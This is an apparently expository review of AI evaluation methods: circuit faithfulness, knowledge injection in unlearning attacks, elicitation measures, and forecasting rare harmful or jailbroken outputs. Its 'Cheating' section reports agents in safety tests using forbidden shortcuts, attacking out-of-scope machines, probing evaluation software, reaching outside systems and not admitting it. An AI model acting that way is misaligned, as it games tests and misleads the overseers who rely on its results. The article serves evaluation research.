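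The test that gives a circuit a higher score isn't necessarily the better one. Zhang and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit scored higher with average values (0.956) than with values from a corrupted prompt (0.644), but reproduced fewer of the model's errors (15.2% versus 40.6%).

The circuit with the higher score can also be the worse one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits and counted how often the one with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. In the greater-than task, this happened in 4.4% of pairs when the score used values from other prompts and in 53.4% when it used zeros. The gap is partly due to the design, because the researchers always used values from other prompts to decide which circuit was better. In the tasks that use ordinary language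 models, the median loss from choosing the wrong circuit was one percentage point with values from other prompts and 14 with zeros.

Geng and colleagues trace the errors to altered signals reaching the circuit from outside. In 96 of 100 selected cases, restoring some of the original signals made the score favour the better circuit. Trying up to 50 sets of signals per case made success easier, but they counted a set only if it also worked on new prompts. The same problem could affect the mixed pairs in the adversarial test. In seven of the ten worst docstring pairs, the same corrupted prompt led the circuit towards the parameter name "file", which didn't occur in the clean prompt. The circuit may have left out something the model needs, or the corrupted prompt may have introduced a signal that the model never encounters in normal use.

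### From samples to proofs

All the worst cases so far came from sampled prompts, so an optimised search could find worse ones. The search would have to stay within the task the circuit is meant to explain. For a circuit that identifies indirect objects, researchers could vary the names, gifts and places in the prompts, using gradients to choose the replacements. Nobody seems to have published such a search against a circuit in a language model, although uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso proposed using worst-case scores to build better circuits.

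Some researchers instead try to prove that no bad input exists. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that a circuit can compute a very different function from the model and happen to agree with it at the point tested. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore require agreement over a whole region of inputs Z. If M(z) and C(z) are now the output scores of the model and the circuit, then

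‖C(z) − M(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

Hadad and colleagues worked with image classifiers, where Z contains every image that differs only slightly from one of the sample images. They joined the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input, then used verification software to prove a limit on how much the two outputs can differ. The circuit starts as the whole model, and the method removes a component only if the proof still succeeds without it. They found 100 circuits this way and, for comparison, 100 with a version that checked only the sample images.

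| Images | Sampled circuits that held over the whole region | Average components, sampled → proved | Average time, sampled → proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 → 19.2 | 0.2 seconds → 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 → 29.6 | 0.1 seconds → 17 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 → 15.8 | 0.3 seconds → 10 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 5.8 → 6.8 | 0.01 seconds → 3 minutes |

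The proved circuits held everywhere in the region and had only one to three more components on average than the sampled circuits. The sampled circuits may still have agreed with the model on nearly every image, since one exception anywhere in the region counts as a failure.

These are small classifiers from an annual verification competition's benchmarks, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification methods are limited for leading models. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for real transformers. *Certified Circuits* (2026) covers GPT-2, but it guarantees that a circuit stays the same when someone edits a limited number of examples in its dataset. Such a circuit can still fail to match the model on a new input.

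*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) shows how hard exact agreement is in a model the size of GPT-2. The tasks were to close a quotation mark or a bracket with the matching type. A bracket circuit that was perfect on 256 prompts got 247 of 256 new ones right. A second search, on 512 prompts, produced a circuit that got 255 of 256 right. A third, on 768 prompts, produced one that was right on all 512 new prompts, but it contained all 144 attention heads. A 17-connection circuit for quotation marks missed one prompt in 512.

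Somani also used a solver, a program that searches systematically for a counterexample or proves that none exists. This is the closest anyone has come to an optimised search on this question. One proposed explanation of a quotation-mark circuit matched the circuit on every example used to construct the explanation, but the solver found a three-symbol input on which the two disagreed.

Somani had to replace parts of the model's attention with a simple program to get a proof at this scale. The resulting circuit has three connections, and the proof covers 1,280 listed prompts. An earlier version of the circuit relied on two attention heads. With both switched off, the full model still chose the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because it had a second way of doing the task that the circuit left out.

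## When does a search create what it claims to find?

Information injection occurs when an evaluation supplies the knowledge or skill that it then attributes to the model. A dictionary in a translation prompt is an obvious example. Injection is harder to spot in a string of 100 odd tokens chosen by an algorithm, or in a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but either can carry knowledge into a model. This is a serious objection to optimised search, because giving a search more freedom to find an answer also makes it more able to supply one, so the result can overestimate what the model contained.

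### Room for an answer key

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, raised this objection to the evidence that unlearning fails. Łucki and colleagues had used an algorithm to find a 100-token prefix that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. It takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits to specify one of four options, so the correct answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions take up

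1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so the prefix can carry

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

The prefix therefore has room for every answer that the model got right. It actually has room to spare, because an answer key that only needs to be right 55% of the time can be much shorter. For accuracy a on four-option questions, the theoretical minimum is

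2 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/3) bits per question.

At 55% that is 0.29 bits, or about 380 bits for the whole test.

The prefix has room for the answers, but it may not contain them. The algorithm tuned it on fewer than ten questions, whose answers total less than 20 bits. A prefix that encoded all of those answers would raise the score on the full test by less than one percentage point. The answers to the other questions would have to come from somewhere else. One possible source is the original model, because the algorithm also favours prefixes that make the unlearned model's activations resemble the original's.

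Feng and colleagues tested whether a prefix could pick up answers from a model trained on them. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the test questions until it overfitted, then tuned a prefix on that copy using seven of the questions. Placing this prefix before each question raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They concluded that optimising a prompt can inject knowledge.

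The rise of about 180 correct answers is too large to be noise. However, the search did not reward the prefix for storing answers to any questions other than the seven. The prefix may have made the model better at taking the test, since a general habit, such as always choosing the longest option, can add many points to a score. A useful check would be to tune another prefix on the ordinary model with the same seven questions. If that prefix helped as much, the gain could be explained without the answers stored in the copy.

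Another of their results points to test-taking. With an optimised prefix, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues graded which letter it preferred, but only 26.3% when they graded the text of its answer. Knowledge should raise both scores, whether the search recovered it or injected it. The gap isn't conclusive, because unlearning may also damage a model's ability to put an answer into words.

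Feng and colleagues recommend a stricter test, the adversarial compression ratio. It divides the length of an answer by the length of the shortest prompt found that makes the model produce it exactly. On the biology questions, the median ratio was 2.5 for the original model, 1.25 after unlearning with RMU and 1.58 after unlearning with NPO. A ratio above 1 suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model already stored some of the text. A freely chosen prompt token can carry 15 bits, while a token of predictable English might need only about 3, so injection could explain any ratio up to about 5.

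### Teaching to the test

Fine-tuning can inject far more into a model than a prompt can. To see whether training on some facts affects scores on others, Feng and colleagues turned TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, into 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before these authors were invented, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although it had no hidden knowledge of the authors to recover. Feng and colleagues attribute this to accidental patterns that the questions share. Each author has ten questions, so the result is most convincing if no author appeared in both the training and the test questions. Their description implies this but doesn't state it.

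An evaluator who fine-tunes an unlearned model on one set of facts therefore can't assume that any improvement on another set comes from the model's memory. Feng and colleagues found that models usually needed fewer examples to relearn when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data. Fine-tuning also restored accuracy on the answer letters more than on the answer texts, particularly after NPO.

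This objection doesn't apply to all the evidence that unlearning leaves knowledge behind. Che and colleagues' input attacks used the same addition for every question, which leaves little room to encode individual answers. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned their model on five samples and recovered correct answers to roughly 400 questions. The samples came from the retain set, and five texts could hardly teach a model 400 facts about a different subject. The final score of 62.4% is also well above what picking the longest option achieves.

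Irrelevant training text makes a cleaner control. Dang and colleagues include an attack that fine-tunes the model on encyclopedia text unrelated to the forgotten subject. *BLUR* (2025) varies how relevant the training text is. For one benchmark, the texts range from passages about films and celebrities loosely related to the forgotten subject, through facts about car brands, to meaningless filler. All of them reversed unlearning to some extent, and texts with more overlap reversed it more. Filler contains no facts for the model to learn, so the recovery it produces is good evidence of what remained in the model. Related text could produce more recovery because it is a better reminder or because it adds new information.

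Sometimes most of the knowledge an attack seems to recover was injected by the attack itself. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes an attacker who has part of the forget set and trains the model on it. On one topic, the unlearned model answered none of 20 questions correctly before the attack, and the attack recovered little beyond the facts it had supplied. NPO+SAM, another unlearning method in the same study, held up less well, and one measure of its leakage rose to 58% after retraining.

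The best comparison is with a model that never learned the facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives such a model the same harmless training as the unlearned one. If U is the unlearned model's score after the attack and C is the control's, the evidence for remaining knowledge is

U − C.

Suppose an attack raises an unlearned model's score from 25% to 60%, and the same attack raises the score of a model that never saw the material from 25% to 45%. The unlearned model gained 35 points, but only 15 of them suggest that it had kept some of the material.

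*UNO* (2025) makes this comparison for image generators, training each on 20 examples of the forgotten kind of image. Some of the unlearned celebrity-face models regained the forgotten attribute more readily than the control did, but every unlearned handwritten-digit model produced fewer of the forgotten images than the control. Unlearning can evidently make a model harder to teach, so a score below the control's doesn't prove that nothing remains. Each figure comes from a single run with 128 generated images.

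### Counting the bits that training supplies

Retraining a large language model without the disputed material is usually too expensive. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) instead propose measuring how much information the fine-tuning supplied.

The loss, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose Alice has a set of questions and answers, Bob has only the questions, and both have the same model. Alice sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, which takes as many bits as the loss. They both train their models on that answer, then move on to the next. By the end, the total number of bits Alice has sent is the sum of the losses, and Bob can reproduce the trained model.

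Some of those bits taught the model nothing general, because even the trained model isn't certain of the answers to new questions. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts them:

EDL = sum over the n training examples of (loss before training on that example − final test loss).

Take 100 four-option questions and a model that begins by guessing, so its loss is 2 bits. After training, its loss on new questions is 0.1 bits, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 93%. If the loss drops to 0.1 after two examples, only those two contribute to the total:

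2 × (2 − 0.1) = 3.8 bits.

If one example is enough, the total is 1.9 bits. If the loss instead falls steadily over all 100 examples, it averages about 1.05 bits, and the total is

100 × (1.05 − 0.1) = 95 bits.

The model starts and finishes at the same level in each case, but the slow version absorbs 25 times as much information as the version that needs two examples. Absorbing little information suggests that the model already had the ability and only had to learn that the task called for it, while absorbing a lot suggests that training taught it something new.

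If the labels are random, a model can memorise them but gets no better at predicting new ones, so the expected EDL is zero, as it should be. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several families of language models and finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked much of a model's best performance. Donoway and colleagues also summarise an experiment in which models were first taught multiplication in a different notation. This made the target task look like elicitation instead of teaching, and cut the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100.

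Limiting how many weights may change also limits how much information a search can inject. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. Ten 32-bit parameters can hold at most 320 bits, which is less than the 380 needed for a 55% answer key to the WMDP biology test. A hundred could hold 3,200 bits, so the parameter limit alone would not rule out injection.

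A small EDL doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge. An evaluator could use very few bits to teach a model to choose the longest option, which would raise its score on the biology questions from 25% to 46%. EDL also counts only the information in the answers, because Bob has the questions from the start. If the questions contain useful facts, the model can learn from them during training, and EDL won't count that information.

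The early part of the curve can reflect the model learning the answer format. A model that quickly learns to begin with "The answer is" will show a sharp fall in loss before it has learned anything about the subject, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. The total number of bits also depends on the training method and learning rate, and no fixed number separates elicitation from teaching. Donoway and colleagues have not yet extended the theory to reinforcement learning.

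### What the model could already reach

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* proposes looking at what the model could do before the extra training. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so a probability above zero means little. The paper instead considers what the model can produce with a realistic budget, which it calls the model's accessible support. If the model already succeeds before the extra training when the evaluator draws many more samples, then training that makes those successes common is elicitation. Training creates a capability if it lets the model produce something it previously couldn't within a realistic budget, perhaps through search, tools or new information.

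Large improvements can therefore occur without any new ability. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a penalty of strength β discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour. At the optimum, the training multiplies the odds of a good answer relative to a bad one by

exp(difference in reward / β).

An answer that was 1,000 times rarer than its competitor becomes equally common once its reward exceeds the competitor's by β ln 1,000, or about 6.9β. This could appear on a benchmark as a jump from about 0.1% to 50%.

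Sampling the original model and measuring the information in the training can give different answers about the same model. A password-locked model might fail in a thousand samples without its password, which would suggest that any later success was new. Yet a single demonstration is sometimes enough to unlock it, so the training supplies little information. Sampling has the opposite problem on multiple-choice tests, where repeated guessing makes almost any model look capable. The 2026 proposal also offers no unique way to calculate accessible support, so the result can depend on the budget the evaluator chooses. Using both methods is more persuasive than using either alone.

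### Probes and maps that learn the task

Interpretability researchers have argued for years about the same problem with probes, which they train to predict some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the property even if the model never does. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed testing how well the same probe could learn arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence that the model computes the property.

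In 2020 Voita and Titov proposed measuring the length of the description needed to transmit the labels, an idea that Donoway and colleagues later built on. The length reflects both the probe's final accuracy and the effort needed to extract the information. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) applied the method to versions of a language model called CoVe. Better versions generally needed shorter descriptions, but the measure could not distinguish between versions across a fairly wide range of quality.

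Probes show only that information is present, so researchers turned to experiments that change it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a method that tests whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. The method trains a reversible map that converts the network's activations into new numbers, some of which stand for a step in the algorithm. The researchers run the network on two inputs, swap those numbers between the runs, convert the results back into activations and let the network finish. Training adjusts the map to raise the method's score, which is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

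Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it, if there are no limits on the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The proof also assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input. In practice, even language models with random weights, which couldn't do the indirect-object task, matched an algorithm for it with a score of 100%. The trained map was evidently computing the answer, and the network was only passing it to the output.

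The 100% score was on new sentences, so testing on unseen examples was not enough to expose the problem. The match failed only when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Held-out questions likewise do little to protect an unlearning test if they share patterns with the questions used in the search.

One response is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the activations but not bend them. With linear maps, a language model's score followed its real performance more closely as it learned the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the restriction on the grounds that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly.

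In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that linear maps can also create false matches. They imagine a model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly, with one extra neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. Nothing in the model reads this neuron. Let g be the direction that records gender, s a perpendicular direction that controls the verb, and

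v = (g + s)/√2.

Suppose two sentences differ by 2 units along g and not at all along s, so they differ by √2 along v. Swapping their values along v changes the activations by √2 × v = g + s, which moves them 1 unit along s, the direction that controls the verb. A larger difference in gender, or a map that stretches the activations, can move them far enough to change "is" to "are". A researcher would then have evidence that the model uses gender to choose the verb, even though only the map connects the two.

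The same method found such false features in real language models, in tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A researcher could guard against them by also searching for a rule that the model clearly doesn't follow, such as one that links gender to the verb. If the search "finds" that rule just as easily, a match with the favoured explanation is weak evidence for it.

### Cheating

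An AI agent can also produce a false positive by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. In AISI's cyber tests, agents have to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system. Some searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't part of the task, or probed the evaluation software for the answer.

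Every model that AISI tested for this behaviour tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports five models and a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. AISI used another language model to detect the attempts and treats its counts as lower bounds because the detector may have missed some.

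These figures don't show how much cheating inflates scores. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating in the results it has reported. But AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A larger search budget makes the problem worse if the evaluator counts any success. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance per attempt of cheating successfully without anyone noticing. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false success is

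1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable safeguard. The models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

One of AISI's tasks was accidentally impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. Evaluators could include impossible tasks on purpose, in a secure environment, because any reported success on one must be false.

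### Controls for a positive result

The right control depends on how the search might have produced the result.

| Possible source of the result | Control |
|---|---|
| The prompt contains the answers | Limit its length, report how many answers the search used, and score it on questions of a different kind |
| The search improved test-taking | Run it on the original model too, and require written answers instead of letters |
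| Fine-tuning taught the facts | Repeat it with filler text, and on a model that never learned the facts |
| Fine-tuning taught a new skill | Sample the original model many more times, and measure the EDL |
| The probe or map learned the task | Repeat the search with arbitrary labels, a random network and a rule known to be false |
| The agent cheated | Read the transcripts of successful runs, and include impossible tasks |

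Feng and colleagues suggest that evaluators set and publish an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may supply. They concede that their ways of measuring this information are rough. Counting the bits in a prompt measures how much information it could carry, which may be far more than it conveys.

To judge the risk of misuse, evaluators also need to know whether an attacker could supply the same information. If five harmless public texts are enough to make a model useful for dangerous work, the danger is real whether the texts revived old knowledge or taught the model something new. A prompt that works only because the evaluator tuned it with the answer key doesn't pose that danger, because an attacker who had the answers wouldn't need the model.

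## Can the missing part be forecast from ordinary samples?

An evaluator who can't run an optimised search, or who worries that the search itself would supply the answer, might try to predict rare failures from ordinary samples. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but it doesn't account for how close each prompt came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that information. A prompt that gets a refusal once may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the highest such chances in a sample tend to grow predictably with the number of prompts.

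### Elicitation probability

The elicitation probability of a prompt is the chance that one randomly sampled answer to it shows a particular behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much of this probability a single answer can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They first generated one answer to each by choosing the most probable token at every step, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

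| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the answers, and at this scale even rare mistakes matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests even if the model never complied. The judge's error rate on Olmo's answers must have been lower, since it flagged only 17.9% of those requests, but errors may account for some of the increase.

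Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to cut the number of answers by a factor of 10 to 20, drawing them from a version of the model that they have steered towards harm. Jones and colleagues mostly calculate the probability that the model writes one particular harmful sentence instead. This takes a single pass, in which they multiply the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

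### Extending the line

Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds, where the score of a prompt with elicitation probability p is

ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.

The score rises with p, from −2.63 at one in a million to 0.37 at one in two. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

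The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. For many distributions, the highest of a large number of draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x is

1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β).

Here μ sets the distribution's location and β its spread. When x is large, ε is small and 1 − exp(−ε) ≈ ε, so the logarithm of this chance is approximately −x/β + μ/β, a straight line in x. Jones and colleagues argue, partly by analogy with the regular improvement of models during training, that language models should behave this way. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that models behave this way.

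They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. By definition, the share of prompts above Q(n) is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print the last line with the wrong sign on b. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the correct version. Converting the score back into a probability gives

−log p = exp(−Q(n)) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

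Since a is negative, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts and finds that the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third, the forecast is:

| Number of prompts, n | −log p | Elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds |
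|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The line has a ≈ −5.7 and b ≈ −19.5. Reversing the sign of b would change the forecast for 10,000 prompts from 0.2% to over 99%.

An evaluator who read only one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failures. But small probabilities add up across a deployment. The chance of at least one failure among n answers, one to each prompt, is

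1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

For 100,000 prompts that follow this line, it is a little over 10%, although the worst prompt will probably fail only about 2% of the time.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of these prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. Misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The figure was 72% in a wider test with samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000.

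They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
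| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Although 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. An evaluator who relies on a single forecast therefore risks a very large error.

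The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, against 72% for the baseline. Some underestimates are unavoidable. Even if an evaluator knew Q(n) exactly, the worst of n random prompts would exceed it about 63% of the time, because the chance that none does is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 37%. The method's rate is lower than 63% because its fitted line usually ran too high, which is safer than running too low.

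Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that used a keyword instead of a fixed sentence. They sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for the keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to use its search budget. In each of 223 comparisons, the team could generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The forecast was right about the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

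### Tails that bend and prompts that are missing

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

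They divide the forecast's error into three parts. One is noise, because ten scores determine the line and another sample would give a different ten. When the scores are plotted in the usual way, noise also tends to make the forecast too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Another is curvature. The forecast will be too low if the highest scores grow faster than the line assumes, and too high if they grow more slowly.

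The remaining error arises when the sample lacks a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a model that had to keep a password secret. Prompts from an optimised attack made up 0.32% of the total. A sample of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts, however carefully, can't predict how the model will respond to the attack prompts.

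Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to fine-tune the model so that the line through a small sample predicts the highest scores in a large one. In the password test, this cut the forecast's squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and greatly lowered the worst probability of a leak. But fine-tuning can also make the forecast more accurate by making the model more dangerous. Without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%.

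Rewording a request can also alter the risk more than a larger sample does. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to Phi-4, the most dangerous rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. They then used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. This was an easier test than a real deployment, because the random split put rewordings of the same request in both groups and the second group was little more than twice the size of the first.

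### Estimating a failure nobody has seen

All these forecasts start from a probability that the evaluator can measure for each prompt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a harder case, in which the model always chooses its most probable token. Each input then either produces a particular token or doesn't, and the task is to estimate how often a random input produces it. Wu and Hilton took tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each method only 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would almost always find no input that produces the token.

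One of their methods needs no example of the behaviour. It records the model's final activations on n random inputs and splits each into two parts, a and b, that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then pairs every a with every b and calculates how many of the n² combinations would produce the token. If the token requires an unusual a and an unusual b, and each occurs once in 10,000 inputs, a sample of 65,536 will contain about 6.5 of each. They form about 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations, or one in 100 million. This is the right answer if a and b are independent, but being uncorrelated does not guarantee that they are.

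Wu and Hilton compared their methods on three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, did best. The recombination method came second. Fitting a bell curve to the models' scores was barely better than guessing the same number every time.

They still see a reason to develop methods that don't search. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but treating the codes as random gives a good estimate of how often that code occurs. The same reasoning would correctly put the failure rate of a signature-based backdoor on random inputs near zero, but this wouldn't protect against someone who holds the key and can trigger the backdoor deliberately.

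The ranking of these methods depends on how an evaluator scores their mistakes. Wu and Hilton used a loss that compares the true probability p with the estimate q:

p/q − log(p/q) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so before scoring, the researchers adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An evaluator would not have those probabilities in practice.

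In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) removed that adjustment and used a family of losses that stay finite at zero. The methods that search inputs often found no example of the rarest tokens, so they estimated their probability as zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

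Parulekar and Liu also propose a new method, which reaches a rare event in stages. If nine successive steps each have a one-in-ten chance, given that the previous step occurred, the whole sequence has a probability of one in a billion. The method generates many artificial activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. It did best on two of the three models and tied on the third when the loss penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. The recombination method did best under a loss that heavily penalised underestimates, because its estimates were usually too high.

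Even the reference values are uncertain for one-in-a-billion events. Wu and Hilton obtained them from 2³² random inputs, which contain only about four examples of such an event, so the standard error is about 48%. Both studies cover a single token and inputs whose tokens are chosen independently, and neither tests a harmful conversation with a large model.

### Using a more failure-prone model

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, work with larger models and complete answers to given prompts. Like the search for falling robots that learned from weaker robots, their method measures failures where they are common. If safety training turned model M into model N, ALE calculates the probability of each next token u from

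log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α[log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)] − a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Setting α to −1 gives the safer model N, and setting it to 0 gives the original model M. Positive values reverse the training further, until failures become frequent.

In one test, the model had to write code that compares two secrets without leaking information through the time it takes. Two thousand answers typically contained no failure. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, or 12%. ALE also calculates from those failures how steeply the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, and extends that slope back to −1. If the slope were 1.7, the estimate for the safer model would be

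12% × exp(−5.5 × 1.7) ≈ 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

An error of only 0.2 in the slope would change the estimate threefold. Even so, 37 of 41 estimates came within a factor of three of direct measurements. For fine-tuned versions of a model with 8 billion weights, about 1,000 labelled answers were enough to estimate rates down to roughly one in 100,000. Measuring such rates directly can take hundreds of thousands of answers. The evaluator needs the token probabilities of both models, and the method works only if reversing the training makes the failure more common.

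Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt other methods from statistical physics to the same problem.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

An attacker can also keep trying the same request with small random changes. If each attempt succeeds with probability θ, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − θ)ᴺ, which falls exponentially as N grows. The average chance of failure across many requests falls more slowly, because attackers soon succeed with the easy requests and the hard ones remain.

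Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that θ varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests that resist every attempt is then approximately

C × N^(−α),

a power law, where C is a constant and α (unrelated to the α in ALE) depends on how many requests have a θ close to zero. An evaluator who has measured the share F(n) that resists n attempts can predict

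F(N) = F(n) × (n/N)^α.

If 40% of requests resist 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% will resist 1,000 attempts and about 6% will resist 10,000. The method used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate at 1,000. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

The attack that works best in a single attempt may not work best over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text were less successful than a specialised attack model at first but more successful by 15 attempts.

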